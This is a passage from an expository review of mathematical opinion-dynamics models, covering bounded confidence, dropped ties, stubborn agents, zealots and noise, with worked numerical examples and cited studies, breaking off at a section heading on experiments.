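Their agents play the Naming Game, a model in which a group tries to agree on a word for some object. Each agent starts with three words. At a meeting, a speaker says one of its words. If the listener does not know the word, it adds it to its list. If it does, both agents discard all their other words. The group has reached consensus when everyone has the same single word. When a speaker and a listener come up, the meeting takes place with probability

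min(1, e^(γσ)) × min(1, e^(β(speaker's status − listener's status)))

Here σ measures how similar the two users' positions in the network are, and it is negative when they are less similar than the speaker is to any of its past contacts. A user's status is the score other users have given them on the site. The numbers γ and β set how much similarity and status matter, and setting either to zero removes that factor's effect. In an earlier study with β = 0.0001, a speaker with a score of 101 got through to a listener with a score of 7,967 about 45% of the time. A speaker with a higher score than the listener always gets through.

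Similarity delayed consensus even when its influence was weak enough to let three quarters of all meetings go ahead. A moderate influence of status offset part of this delay. When status mattered so much that nobody listened to a lower-ranked user, consensus became so slow that the simulations did not reach it in the time allowed.

Some of the delay must come from the cancelled meetings, since cancelling a quarter of them at random would make the process take a third longer. But a moderate influence of status also cancels meetings and yet speeds up agreement, so it matters which meetings are lost. Hasani-Mavriqi and colleagues compared the top tenth of users by status with the remaining majority. Moderate deference to status mainly stopped the majority from unsettling the top users' opinions, and barely reduced conversations within the majority. Copying only similar users reduced those conversations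 too. Since most users belong to the majority, an opinion can't spread widely unless they pass it on to one another.

The simulations use real networks and status scores, but the agents' opinions began as random words, so the results do not show whether Reddit or StackExchange users agree sooner when they defer to status. Unlike in Axelrod's model, similarity here depends on the users' past contacts, which stay the same while their opinions change, and it makes some meetings unlikely but none impossible. It can therefore slow consensus but cannot make a disagreement permanent.

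Strict deference to status can prevent full consensus. The earlier study, *The Influence of Social Status on Consensus Building in Collaboration Networks* (Hasani-Mavriqi, Geigl and colleagues, 2015), allowed only users with a direct link to meet. When opinions could flow only from higher to lower status, a few users never adopted the common word, probably because a user who outranks all of their contacts is influenced by none of them. Two such users can settle on different words, and a contact they share will keep hearing both.

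## Disagreement that ends contact: confidence limits and dropped ties

Agents who copy only similar neighbours can end up permanently disagreeing, and so can agents who average opinions but ignore any too far from their own. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) traces the idea of ignoring distant opinions to two teams who presented it independently in 2000, Rainer Hegselmann with Ulrich Krause and Guillaume Deffuant with his colleagues. In both models, opinions are numbers, usually between 0 and 1. In the basic versions, all agents have the same confidence bound d, which sets how far an opinion can be from an agent's own before the agent ignores it.

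In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, agents meet in pairs. At each step, two agents i and j come up at random. If their opinions differ by more than d, nothing happens. Otherwise they move towards each other:

new x_i = x_i + μ(x_j − x_i)

new x_j = x_j + μ(x_i − x_j)

The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets how far they move. At μ = 1/2 they meet halfway.

In the Hegselmann–Krause model, all agents update at once, and each hears everyone within reach:

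new x_i = the mean of all x_j for which |x_j − x_i| ≤ d

The mean includes the agent's own opinion. This is French's averaging rule, except that French's network is fixed, while here the opinions in each round determine who listens to whom in that round. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, used such models to study when a group reaches consensus, splits into two camps or breaks into many.

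### Three agents

Suppose three agents start at 0, 0.3 and 0.6, with a bound of 0.35. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, the middle agent averages all three opinions and stays at 0.3. The first agent averages 0 and 0.3 and moves to 0.15, while the third averages 0.3 and 0.6 and moves to 0.45. All three are now within 0.35 of one another, so in the second round they all move to 0.3.

With a bound of 0.25, no agent listens to any other, so no opinion changes. If the bound is 0.35 but the third agent starts at 0.7, the first two agents meet at 0.15 and the third stays at 0.7. Their agreement increases the distance between the third agent and its nearest neighbour from 0.4 to 0.55.

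Pairwise meetings can change the outcome. In the first case, with opinions 0, 0.3 and 0.6 and a bound of 0.35, the agents agreed after two rounds of simultaneous averaging. If they instead meet in pairs and settle halfway, the group always splits. When the middle agent meets the first, both move to 0.15, which is 0.45 from the third and beyond the bound. When it meets the third, both move to 0.45, which is just as far from the first.

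Smaller steps give the middle agent time to interact with both of the others. At μ = 0.1, a meeting with the first agent moves it only to 0.27, which is still close enough to interact with the agent at 0.6. A second meeting in a row with the first agent would end that contact.

### How a connected group comes apart

A group is connected if no gap between neighbouring opinions exceeds the confidence bound. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, report that under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, connected groups of three or four always reach agreement, but larger ones may split.

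Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics*, give an example with six agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With a bound of 0.35, they all reach 0.5 in six rounds. With a bound of 0.2, every agent can still hear its neighbours at the start, yet the group ends in two camps. Working through the rounds shows why. The two halves are mirror images, so the first four agents are enough:

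| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Gap between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.243 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.332 |

For four rounds, agents 3 and 4 get closer. But agent 1 is also moving inwards, and by round 4 it is within reach of agent 3. Agent 3 now hears two agents on its left and only one on its right, so it moves left. Agent 4 hears more agents on its right, so it moves right, and agents 3 and 4 lose contact. If the agents had kept listening to their original neighbours, they would all have agreed.

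Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, compared permanent and changing links among 100 agents. The agents reached consensus when they kept permanent links to everyone whose starting opinion was within 0.15 of their own. With the same starting opinions and the same 0.15 limit, they formed several camps when they chose again each round whom to listen to.

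If all agents have the same bound and opinions lie on a single scale, a gap wider than the bound never closes, because the agents on each side hear only their own side and can't move towards the other. With several issues, a gap can close. Suppose the bound is 1, and two people agree on taxes but differ moderately on schools, while a third holds the middle position on schools but a different view on taxes. Their opinions on taxes and schools are (0, 0.4), (0, −0.4) and (0.95, 0). The third person is about 1.03 from each of the others and hears neither. Once the first two agree at (0, 0), the third is 0.95 away, which is within the bound, and in the next round all three agree.

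Contact can also be harder when agents hold opinions on several issues. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that a large enough disagreement on one issue stops two agents from influencing each other on any of the others.

### How wide the bound must be

For 1,000 agents with random starting opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues found that the Hegselmann–Krause rule leads to consensus when the confidence bound d exceeds about 0.23. Below that, the number of camps is roughly 1/(2d) as a rule of thumb. At d = 0.05 this predicts ten camps, but the researchers typically found about eight.

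The corresponding threshold for pairwise meetings depends on how strictly consensus is defined. Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner (2003) found that in a very large, well-mixed population whose opinions start evenly spread across the scale, everyone agrees only if d is above 1/2. Below that, small groups remain separate near the ends of the scale, but one large central group still contains nearly everybody until d falls to about 0.27, when it splits in two.

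A wider bound does not always mean fewer camps. Proskurnikov and Tempo ran the Hegselmann–Krause rule on a single set of 100 random opinions with different bounds:

| Bound | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final camps | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, found that as the bound shrinks, consensus gives way to two camps, then returns for a range of smaller bounds. A few agents left in the centre can bring it back, and a small change in the bound can determine whether any remain there. Suppose ten agents hold 0.35, ten hold 0.65 and one holds 0.5, with a bound of 0.2. The camps are too far apart to influence each other, but the middle agent influences both. Each round, averaging with that agent moves both camps one eleventh of the remaining distance to 0.5.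 After five rounds the camps are within 0.2 of each other, and in the sixth everyone agrees. Without the middle agent, the camps would stay 0.3 apart.

Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, acknowledges that his 2002 paper with Krause wrongly suggested smooth transitions as the confidence bound grows. He now calls them "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". A single threshold such as 0.23 therefore describes what typically happens when many agents start with random opinions, and doesn't predict whether a small committee will agree.

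### Why equal bounds bring the process to rest

When all agents have the same confidence bound d, the Hegselmann–Krause process always stops after finitely many rounds. Any two agents then either agree exactly or hold opinions more than d apart. One proof takes the squared distance between each pair of agents' opinions, or d² if that is smaller, and adds these values over all pairs. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that this total falls in every round in which any agent's opinion changes.

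For the three agents at 0, 0.3 and 0.6 with a bound of 0.35, the total goes from 0.30 to 0.14 to 0. Because the total can't return to an earlier value, the group can't return to an earlier arrangement. The process takes at most on the order of N³ rounds to stop, and some starting positions need on the order of N².

The argument relies on influence running both ways. When all agents have the same confidence bound, i hears j exactly when j hears i. If one agent has a wider bound than another, it may hear someone who doesn't hear it, and the total can rise.

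### Agents with different bounds

More open-minded agents can help a group agree. In the example that ended at 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7, widening only the middle agent's bound from 0.35 to 0.45 lets it hear the third agent from the start, although the third doesn't yet hear it. The middle agent moves to 0.33 and then to 0.39, close enough for the third agent to hear it. Two rounds later, all three hold about 0.44. Bernardo and colleagues report a similar tendency in simulations, where groups with mixed bounds reach consensus more easily than uniform ones.

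Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) prove in *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* that when agents with different confidence bounds meet in pairs, their opinions settle with probability 1. In the limit, any two agents either agree or differ by at least the larger of their two bounds.

Settling can take arbitrarily long, however. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, three agents start at 0, 0.75 and 1.25, with bounds of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and μ is 1/3. The last two influence each other and converge on 1. The third approaches 1 from above, so the first agent always stays just outside its bound, and the group ends at 0, 1 and 1.

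If the third agent instead starts one millionth lower, at 1.249999, the first eleven meetings between the last two agents go almost exactly as before. After the twelfth, the third agent's opinion is just below 1, so the first agent can now influence it. All the opinions are then less than 1 apart, and by Chen and colleagues' theorem the agents must reach consensus instead of splitting permanently.

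For almost two decades, researchers conjectured that when agents average simultaneously, their opinions always settle, even when their confidence bounds differ. Simulations seemed to support this. Etesami and Touri (2026), in *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge*, disproved it with an example in which six agents' opinions repeat every ten rounds.

Their agents form two mirror-image halves. In the left half, an end agent with a bound of 0.001 stays at 0, an outer agent has a bound of 0.25, and an inner agent has a bound of 0.59. The right half has the same bounds, with its end agent at 1.

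| Round | Inner agent | Outer agent | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.139 | The outer agent hears only the end agent and halves its distance to 0 each round |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.009 | The inner agent can no longer hear the outer agent on the far side, and drops |
| 5 | 0.252 | 0.004 | The outer agent now hears the inner one and moves up |
| 9 | 0.282 | 0.135 | The inner agent hears the far side again and jumps back |
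| 10 | 0.400 | 0.139 | The cycle repeats |

Each agent's change of opinion eventually breaks or restores another agent's contact, so no agent's opinion ever settles. Every agent gives weight to its own opinion, which prevents endless cycles in ordinary averaging when influence connects everyone, but not here, because the network keeps changing. If the same six agents met in random pairs, Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that their opinions would settle.

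Proskurnikov and Zabarianska (2026), in *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics*, found an even simpler cycle among agents with opinions on three issues. They measure the distance between two agents by summing their differences across the issues. Four agents sit at (0, 0, 0), (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9), and their bounds are too small for them to hear anyone else. A fifth has a bound of 10.5 and starts at (1, 1, 1). It is 3 away from the first agent and 10 from each of the others, so it hears them all and moves to the mean, (2, 2, 2). There it is 6 away from the first agent and 11 from each of the others, so it hears only the first and moves halfway towards (0, 0, 0), back to (1, 1, 1).

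With other positions, five agents can produce a cycle of any length of two or more rounds. Proskurnikov and Zabarianska also prove that no group of fewer than five can cycle, whatever the number of issues or the measure of distance. Their construction fails for ordinary straight-line distance, and they leave open whether five agents can cycle with only two issues.

Agents may also differ in how far their influence reaches rather than in how far they listen. In *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics*, Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026) describe 53 such agents whose opinions approach a cycle of 55 rounds. They note that small changes to the starting opinions do not destroy these cycles, so a random start should have some chance of producing one. Nobody knows how large that chance is, or whether opinions can keep changing forever without repeating. The many past simulations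 that settled suggest that cycles are uncommon.

### Weak influence is not the same as none

The outcome of averaging, like that of copying, depends on whether distant opinions count for very little or for nothing. A theorem that Proskurnikov and Tempo present covers both cases. It assumes that every agent always gives its own opinion a weight of at least δ, a fixed positive number, that every other influence weight is either zero or at least δ, and that influence always runs both ways. Then all opinions settle, and any two agents who never permanently stop influencing each other end up agreeing. If the weights on the links of a connected group never fall below δ, the whole group therefore reaches consensus. Under a hard cut-off, some weights can become zero and stay there, and the theorem then guarantees agreement only within each group that remains connected.

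The theorem requires the weights to stay above a fixed minimum, because weights that keep shrinking can leave a disagreement unresolved. Weights that depend only on the distance between opinions meet this requirement if even the most distant opinions get some weight, because distances never grow beyond their starting range.

To test a less strict cut-off, Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues kept the bound of 0.15 but let each agent take account of any more distant opinion with a probability of 0.001 per round. The camps formed as before, then merged into a single consensus. The same happened with 1,000 agents, even when their bounds were very narrow.

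By a rough calculation, two camps of 50 agents each that start 0.3 apart are back within the bound of 0.15 after about a year of daily rounds. In an average round, the rare exceptions move each agent about a thousandth of the way towards the other camp, so the gap shrinks by about 0.2% per round and halves in roughly 350 rounds. Larger camps take no longer, provided they are equal in size, because each agent then has more chances to hear the other side. When agents copy at random, by contrast, the time to agreement grows with the population.

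A steep decline in influence as opinions diverge doesn't preserve the camps either. In another version, Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues made the probability of influence fall so fast that two agents half the opinion scale apart affected each other about once in a million rounds. All twenty simulated populations still reached consensus, after about 30,000 rounds on average.

Bounded confidence therefore solves Abelson's puzzle only if people ignore those who differ too much from them, either completely or so nearly completely that the remaining influence acts too slowly to matter. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues consider total disregard unrealistic. They could restore stable camps without assuming it, but only by letting agents sometimes adopt a random opinion.

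### Copy your neighbour or find a new one

People can reduce someone's influence to exactly zero by no longer seeing them. In the models so far, distance decides whether an agent listens, but agents never choose new contacts. Holme and Newman (2006) combined the voter model with this choice. Their agents hold separate options instead of numbers on a scale, and each step works as follows:

1. Pick an agent at random, and one of its links.
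2. With probability φ, the agent keeps its opinion and moves the other end of the link to a random agent who already shares that opinion.
3. Otherwise, the agent adopts its neighbour's opinion.

The number of links never changes. The process stops once every link joins two agents who agree, so all agents in each connected part of the network then hold the same opinion.

At φ = 0, nobody drops a tie, so the model is the ordinary voter model. Nobody changes opinion at φ = 1, and the supporters of each option end up linked only to one another. Holme and Newman found a sharp transition between these extremes. In simulations with four links per agent on average and about ten initial supporters for each opinion, the transition came at φ ≈ 0.46. Below this rate, one opinion took over a large part of the population. Above it, the network broke into many small like-minded parts, none much larger than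 the group that held its opinion at the start.

Counting the links between agents who disagree shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose that every agent has four links and few disagreements remain. Dropping a tie removes one disagreement. Copying also removes one, but if the agent's other three contacts share its old opinion, it now disagrees with all three, so the total rises by two. The two effects balance when φ = 2(1 − φ), or φ = 2/3. The true tipping point is lower because the three new disagreements all involve the same agent, which will agree with all three contacts again if it copies any one of them.

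Below the tipping point, copying creates disagreements as fast as people drop them, so the network stays connected long enough for the voter model's slow drift to favour one opinion. Above it, the disagreements disappear while each opinion still has about as many supporters as it had at the start.

### Who the new partner is

In Holme and Newman's model, agents replace a lost contact with someone who shares their opinion. Durrett and colleagues (2012) compared this with choosing the new contact at random from the whole population. They used two opinions and measured the share of agents who still held the minority opinion when the process stopped.

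If the new partner always agrees, the outcome changes abruptly at a critical rate of dropping ties. When 30% of the population starts with the minority opinion, almost nobody holds it at the end if the rate is just below critical, but about 30% still do if it is just above. The critical rate is the same for any starting split.

If the new partner is random, the change is gradual. As people drop ties more readily, the minority's final share rises from near zero until it reaches 30%, and then stays there. The critical rate now depends on the starting split. Below that rate, the final share doesn't depend on the starting split, so a population that starts at 50% ends with the same minority share as one that starts at 30%.

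Durrett and colleagues explain the contrast by tracking the number of disagreeing links. Below the critical rate, this number quickly reaches a level that depends on the current balance of opinion, then changes slowly as that balance drifts. The process stops when no disagreeing links remain. If new partners always agree, this happens only when one opinion has almost disappeared, but if new partners are random, it happens earlier, while a sizeable minority remains.

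The choice of partner therefore matters, and it isn't obvious which version is more realistic. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *An Adaptive Networks Model to Simulate Consensus Formation Driven by Social Identity*, object that Holme and Newman's agents must know other agents' opinions before contact. They describe a version of the Deffuant–Weisbuch model that avoids this. If two linked agents' opinions are within the bound, the opinions move closer together. Otherwise, one agent may drop the link and connect to a random agent, whose opinion it learns only later.

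Zhang and colleagues also object that all agents in these models drop ties at the same rate, whatever their surroundings. In their own model, an agent first checks whether most of its neighbours are similar to it. If so, it moves towards the average opinion of those similar neighbours. If not, it replaces a tie.

A split through dropped ties should also withstand occasional contact better than one that depends on a confidence bound. Suppose Holme and Newman's network has separated above the tipping point, and a chance meeting links two people from different parts. One of them will probably drop the tie soon. If one copies the other instead, the few new disagreements this creates tend to die out too. Either side can gain members this way, so the parts may slowly change in size. But their opinions don't steadily move closer, as they do when two camps of averaging agents occasionally hear each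 other.

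## Stubborn members and spontaneous changes of mind

Confidence bounds and dropped ties keep a group divided by ending contact between people who disagree. Disagreement can also last among people who continue to influence each other. Two members with different opinions who never yield are enough to cause this, as are members who yield only partway or who occasionally change their minds for reasons of their own.

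### One who never yields, and two

A stubborn agent influences others but gives weight only to its own opinion, so it forms a closed group by itself. If there is only one such agent and its influence reaches everyone, the averaging theorem implies that all the others converge to its opinion. The same happens when agents copy opinions instead of averaging them, as in the group of three whose only B-holder never copied anyone.

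A stubborn agent can take a long time to win, however. If everyone else gives equal weight to all N agents, averaging moves them 1/N of the remaining distance towards the stubborn agent's opinion each round. Under copying, the expected number of opponents falls at about the same rate. In a committee of ten, the others move about two thirds of the way to the stubborn member's opinion in ten rounds. In a city of a million people who update once a day, the same shift would take more than 2,700 years.

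Two stubborn agents who disagree rule out consensus, and what happens to the others depends on how they respond. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example in which agents 1 and 3 are stubborn and agent 2 gives equal weight to all three opinions, including its own. If agent 1 holds 0, agent 3 holds 1 and agent 2 starts at 0.2, repeated averaging moves agent 2 to 0.4, then 0.47, then 0.49. Its opinion approaches 0.5, where the influences of the two stubborn agents cancel.

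If agent 2 copies instead, it keeps switching between 0 and 1, on average once every three updates. Its opinion again averages 0.5 over a long period, but it never holds that opinion.

In a larger network, the backward walks that trace an opinion to its source determine each agent's long-run behavior. A walk now stops when it reaches a stubborn agent. If every stubborn agent holds either 0 or 1, the probability that an agent's walk stops at one holding 1 equals that agent's final opinion under averaging, and the long-run share of time it holds 1 under copying. The starting opinions of non-stubborn agents make no difference in the long run.

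The same walks show how far a single stubborn agent's influence extends on an infinite lattice. Walks always reach the stubborn agent on a line or a square grid, but on a cubic lattice only about a third of walks that start at a neighbouring agent reach it, and fewer of those that start further away. *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012) describes a similar contrast for a voter who is biased towards one opinion rather than stubborn.

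Stubborn influence can also come from outside the group. In Taylor's 1968 model, agents average one another's opinions with those of sources that never change their position, such as newspapers or broadcasters. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that opinions settle if every agent is influenced by at least one source, directly or through other agents. If the sources disagree, the agents usually end up disagreeing too.

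### Holding on to a first opinion

Complete stubbornness is an extreme assumption. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in which people yield to others but keep some attachment to their first opinion. Each agent has a susceptibility λ_i between 0 and 1. In each round, it gives weight λ_i to the weighted mean of current opinions and the remaining 1 − λ_i to the opinion it started with:

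x(t+1) = ΛWx(t) + (I − Λ)x(0)

Here Λ is a table with the susceptibilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is a table with ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every susceptibility is 1, the model is DeGroot's averaging model. An agent with susceptibility 0 is completely stubborn.

Once opinions stop changing, x(t+1) and x(t) are equal, and solving the equation gives

x(∞) = (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ)x(0)

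Proskurnikov and Tempo prove that opinions converge to this limit from any starting opinions if every agent is either somewhat attached to its own starting opinion or influenced, directly or through others, by an agent who is. Each final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, but the weights can differ from agent to agent.

Take two agents who start at 0 and 1, attend only to each other and give half their weight to their first opinion:

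| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The two agents agree after one round, but each then moves back towards its own first opinion. In the limit, agent 1's opinion is halfway between 0 and agent 2's opinion, and agent 2's opinion is halfway between agent 1's opinion and 1.

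Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that this is ordinary averaging with an extra stubborn agent for each member, fixed at that member's first opinion. The two agents behave like the middle pair in a line of four in which the agents at the ends never change their opinions.

The final gap depends on how firmly the agents hold to their initial opinions. If both have susceptibility λ, the final gap is (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times the initial gap. At λ = 0.9 that is about 5%, which most people would call agreement.

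The model can also be interpreted as agents choosing opinions to minimise their discomfort. An agent's discomfort is the squared distance from the opinions it hears, weighted by λ_i, plus the squared distance from its first opinion, weighted by 1 − λ_i. Each update minimises the agent's own discomfort, given what the others currently think. In the limit, no agent can reduce its discomfort by moving alone. But the two agents at 1/3 and 2/3 would both be more comfortable at 0.4 and 0.6, where their total discomfort is 10% lower. Neither moves there because each ignores how its own move would reduce the other's discomfort.

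### Can attachment produce two camps?

In a well-mixed group, attachment to first opinions doesn't create camps. If everyone has susceptibility λ and listens equally to everyone, each person's distance from the group's mean shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size. The opinions move closer together, but the shape of their distribution stays the same.

Communities with little contact, however, can end up with separate ranges of opinion even if their opinions overlapped widely at first. Suppose the members of two equal-sized communities have susceptibility 0.9 and give 99% of their attention to their own community and 1% to the other. Opinions start evenly spread from 0.1 to 0.7 in the first community and from 0.3 to 0.9 in the second. Differences within each community shrink to a tenth of their original size, but the gap between the two averages shrinks only to 85%. The first community ends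 between about 0.39 and 0.44 and the second between about 0.56 and 0.61.

Plain averaging would also separate them at first, but the two camps would then merge. Here they stay where they are, although their members never stop listening to each other. This is a good answer to Abelson's puzzle for divisions that hold steady. It can't explain a division that widens beyond the range of the initial opinions, and it doesn't explain why the communities started with different averages.

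The exact distribution of stubbornness may matter less than its overall amount. *Probabilistic analysis of agent-based opinion formation models* compares populations in which half the agents are fully stubborn and half fully susceptible with populations in which everyone is in between, and finds qualitatively similar outcomes. This makes sense in a well-mixed group if the stubborn half is typical of the whole, because the average distance from the mean opinion halves in both cases. In the first, the stubborn agents stay where they are and the rest move to the mean, while in the second everyone moves halfway there.

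### Evidence from small groups

Friedkin and Johnsen tested their model on small groups that discussed dilemmas. *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) used the same design with 30 groups of four students, and each group worked through fifteen dilemmas. The students decided how confident of success, from 0 to 100%, somebody should be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a lower payoff.

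Each student privately recorded an opinion, took part in the discussion and then gave a final opinion. Afterwards, each student divided 100 points between themselves and the others to show whose views had influenced theirs. The researchers used these points as the influence weights, and used the share that students gave themselves to measure their attachment to their first opinions, so there were no parameters left to fit.

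The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the students' final opinions and 0.81 with their changes of opinion. The second correlation is more impressive, because a model could predict final opinions fairly well just by assuming that people hardly change their minds.

The main weakness is that students reported the weights after the discussion. Someone whose opinion had ended up close to a colleague's might therefore have overstated that colleague's influence. The results support the model as an account of how influence is related to opinion change, but they don't show that it can forecast a discussion. The students also held on to their first opinions somewhat less than the model predicted.

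Stubbornness in these groups changed from one discussion to the next. Students whose initial opinions had carried more weight in earlier discussions tended to be less open to influence in the next one, and students more often refused to be influenced at all in later discussions. In theory, this feedback usually leaves one member closed to influence and everyone else open. The group would then agree on that member's initial opinion.

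### A few zealots on each side

When people copy each other's opinions, a handful of stubborn agents can keep a very large population divided. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, call such agents zealots. They assign Z zealots to each of two opinions in a well-mixed population and let everyone else copy freely.

The balance between the two opinions never settles. With many zealots, A's share follows a bell curve centered on one half. The curve's width is proportional to 1/√Z and hardly depends on population size. With a hundred zealots on each side, the share is within about seven percentage points of one half 95% of the time, even in a population of a million. With one zealot on each side, every split is equally likely, from almost all A to almost all B.

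Population size affects how quickly the zealots restore the balance. On average, an imbalance shrinks by a factor of e every N/(2Z) rounds. With a hundred zealots on each side, that takes 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, in the city of a million.

If one side has more zealots, the remaining voters split, on average, in the same ratio as the zealots. With 120 zealots for A and 60 for B, an average of two thirds of the remaining voters hold A.

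On a ring, where people copy only their immediate neighbours, the zealots' positions also matter. Everyone between two zealots with the same opinion eventually agrees with them for good. If the two zealots disagree, a single boundary between opinions A and B wanders back and forth between them forever.

### Changing one's mind unprompted

People may also change their minds without copying anyone. In the noisy voter model, each agent copies as usual, but also switches to the other opinion spontaneously with a small probability r per round. The economist Alan Kirman used this model to describe ants choosing between two identical food sources. Ants recruit nestmates from one source to the other, and occasionally an ant changes source on its own.

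When agents sometimes change their minds spontaneously, which modelers call noise, unanimity is no longer permanent and the process never ends. Starnini and colleagues simulated 500 agents who could all copy one another, using two noise rates. At r = 1/2000, the group stayed close to unanimity for long periods and occasionally switched to the opposite opinion. At r = 1/50, each opinion continued to be held by roughly half the agents.

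In the long run, the probability of finding a share x of the agents holding A is approximately proportional to

[2x(1 − x) + r]^(rN − 1)

If rN is below 1, the exponent is negative, so states near unanimity, where x(1 − x) is smallest, are the most likely. If rN is above 1, the most likely state is an even split. By this formula, at least 90% of the agents agree about 62% of the time when rN = 0.25 and almost never when rN = 10, the two values used in the simulations.

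The boundary depends on group size because spontaneous changes have the same effect as zealots. In each round, an agent has a chance of about Z/N of copying one of Z zealots on the other side, whatever everyone else thinks. A spontaneous change with probability r is therefore equivalent to rN zealots on each side. At r = 1/2000, a group of 500 has the equivalent of a quarter of a zealot on each side, a group of 2,000 has one and a group of 20,000 has ten. (The corresponding boundary in Axelrod's model also falls as the population grows.)

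The timing of the reversals depends less on group size. When the group is nearly unanimous, about rN agents per round change their minds spontaneously, and each dissenting opinion has about a 1/N chance of taking over. A successful takeover therefore begins about once every 1/r rounds. Biancalani, Dyson and McKane (2013), in *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*, calculate the average time from unanimity on one side to unanimity on the other. For groups well below the critical size of 1/r, this time is roughly 1/r + 2N rounds, or about 3,000 rounds for 500 agents at r = 1/2000.

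This offers a way to test the explanation on real ants, which tend to crowd at one of two identical food sources and later move to the other. If random copying is the cause, crowding should disappear in colonies above the critical size. If ants instead favour whichever source is already more popular, larger colonies should stay at one source for longer. Food supplies also affect when colonies switch, which complicates the test. In *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026), a source slowly runs down as the colony uses it, so the colony becomes more likely to leave the longer it stays, and is unlikely to switch again soon after moving.

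### When people follow two who agree

The effects of noise and zealots are much weaker if people change their minds only when several others agree. In the q-voter model with panels of two, spontaneous changes at rate r turn the drift in A's share into

(2x − 1)(x(1 − x) − r)

If r is below 1/4, a large group moves towards a lopsided state in which x(1 − x) = r. At r = 1/50, the majority opinion has 98% support in this state. That level of support doesn't depend on group size, but the majority takes far longer to reverse in a larger group. With one-neighbour copying, a large group with the same noise rate would stay close to an even split.

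The formula also applies if zealots replace noise, with a fraction r of the group committed to each opinion. With 10% zealots for A and 10% for B, one opinion can still keep about 89% of the group. At 25% on each side, lopsided states are no longer possible and the group divides evenly. Starnini and colleagues report that voter models typically have such a critical density of zealots when an opinion's influence grows faster than its number of supporters. Mobilia and colleagues' conclusion that a few zealots can prevent a robust majority therefore applies when people copy individuals, but not when they follow groups.

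### How many it takes to turn a group

If only one side has committed members, they can aim to win over everyone else. Under averaging or one-neighbour copying, one committed member is enough, given time. Under majority rule, a small committed minority can fail to win over the rest.

Suppose a fraction c of a large, well-mixed group is committed to A, and everyone else starts with B. Three people at a time meet and adopt their majority opinion, except that committed members never change. A trio with two A-holders gains a supporter for A. A trio with one A-holder loses one, unless that person is committed. If x is A's total share, including the committed members, A grows when

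x² > (x − c)(1 − x)

With c = 15%, A grows to 20% and stalls, because its uncommitted supporters switch back as fast as new ones join. A would win only if something else pushed it above 37.5%. With c = 20%, A keeps growing and, if everyone updates once a day, reaches 99% support in about three weeks. The tipping point for c is 3 − 2√2, or about 17%.

Panels of two have the same tipping point. If people follow only larger unanimous panels, the same method gives higher figures:

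| People who must agree to change someone's mind | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 30% |

Latané concluded from his experiments that each additional person adds less influence than the one before. If so, there is no tipping point, and Starnini and colleagues report that no number of committed members on one side can enforce consensus. For example, if influence grows with the square root of numbers, a 30% committed minority raises A's support to only about 74%, because the remaining B-holders have influence out of proportion to their number.

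According to *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024), experiments suggest that social conventions have tipping points, beyond which a group's behaviour can change dramatically. This is evidence against one-neighbour copying, under which a larger committed minority only wins sooner. The fraction at which a group tips could also indicate how many people must agree before somebody follows them, but a small laboratory group would give only a rough estimate, because chance can tip it even below that fraction. In a group of twenty under majority rule, for example, three committed members are below the tipping point. Their opinion typically has four supporters, but a chance rise to eight is enough for the drift to carry it to a win.

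## How people respond to one another's opinions in experiments

The theories so far differ on four points about individual behaviour. People may copy somebody's opinion outright or move only part of the way towards it. Their first opinion may continue to influence them, or stop doing so once they have moved away from it. Influence may fall to zero when two opinions are too far apart, or it may only weaken. One other person may be enough to change somebody's mind, or it may take several who agree. Experimenters can test all four by recording people's opinions, showing them other people's, and asking again.

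### Copying or averaging

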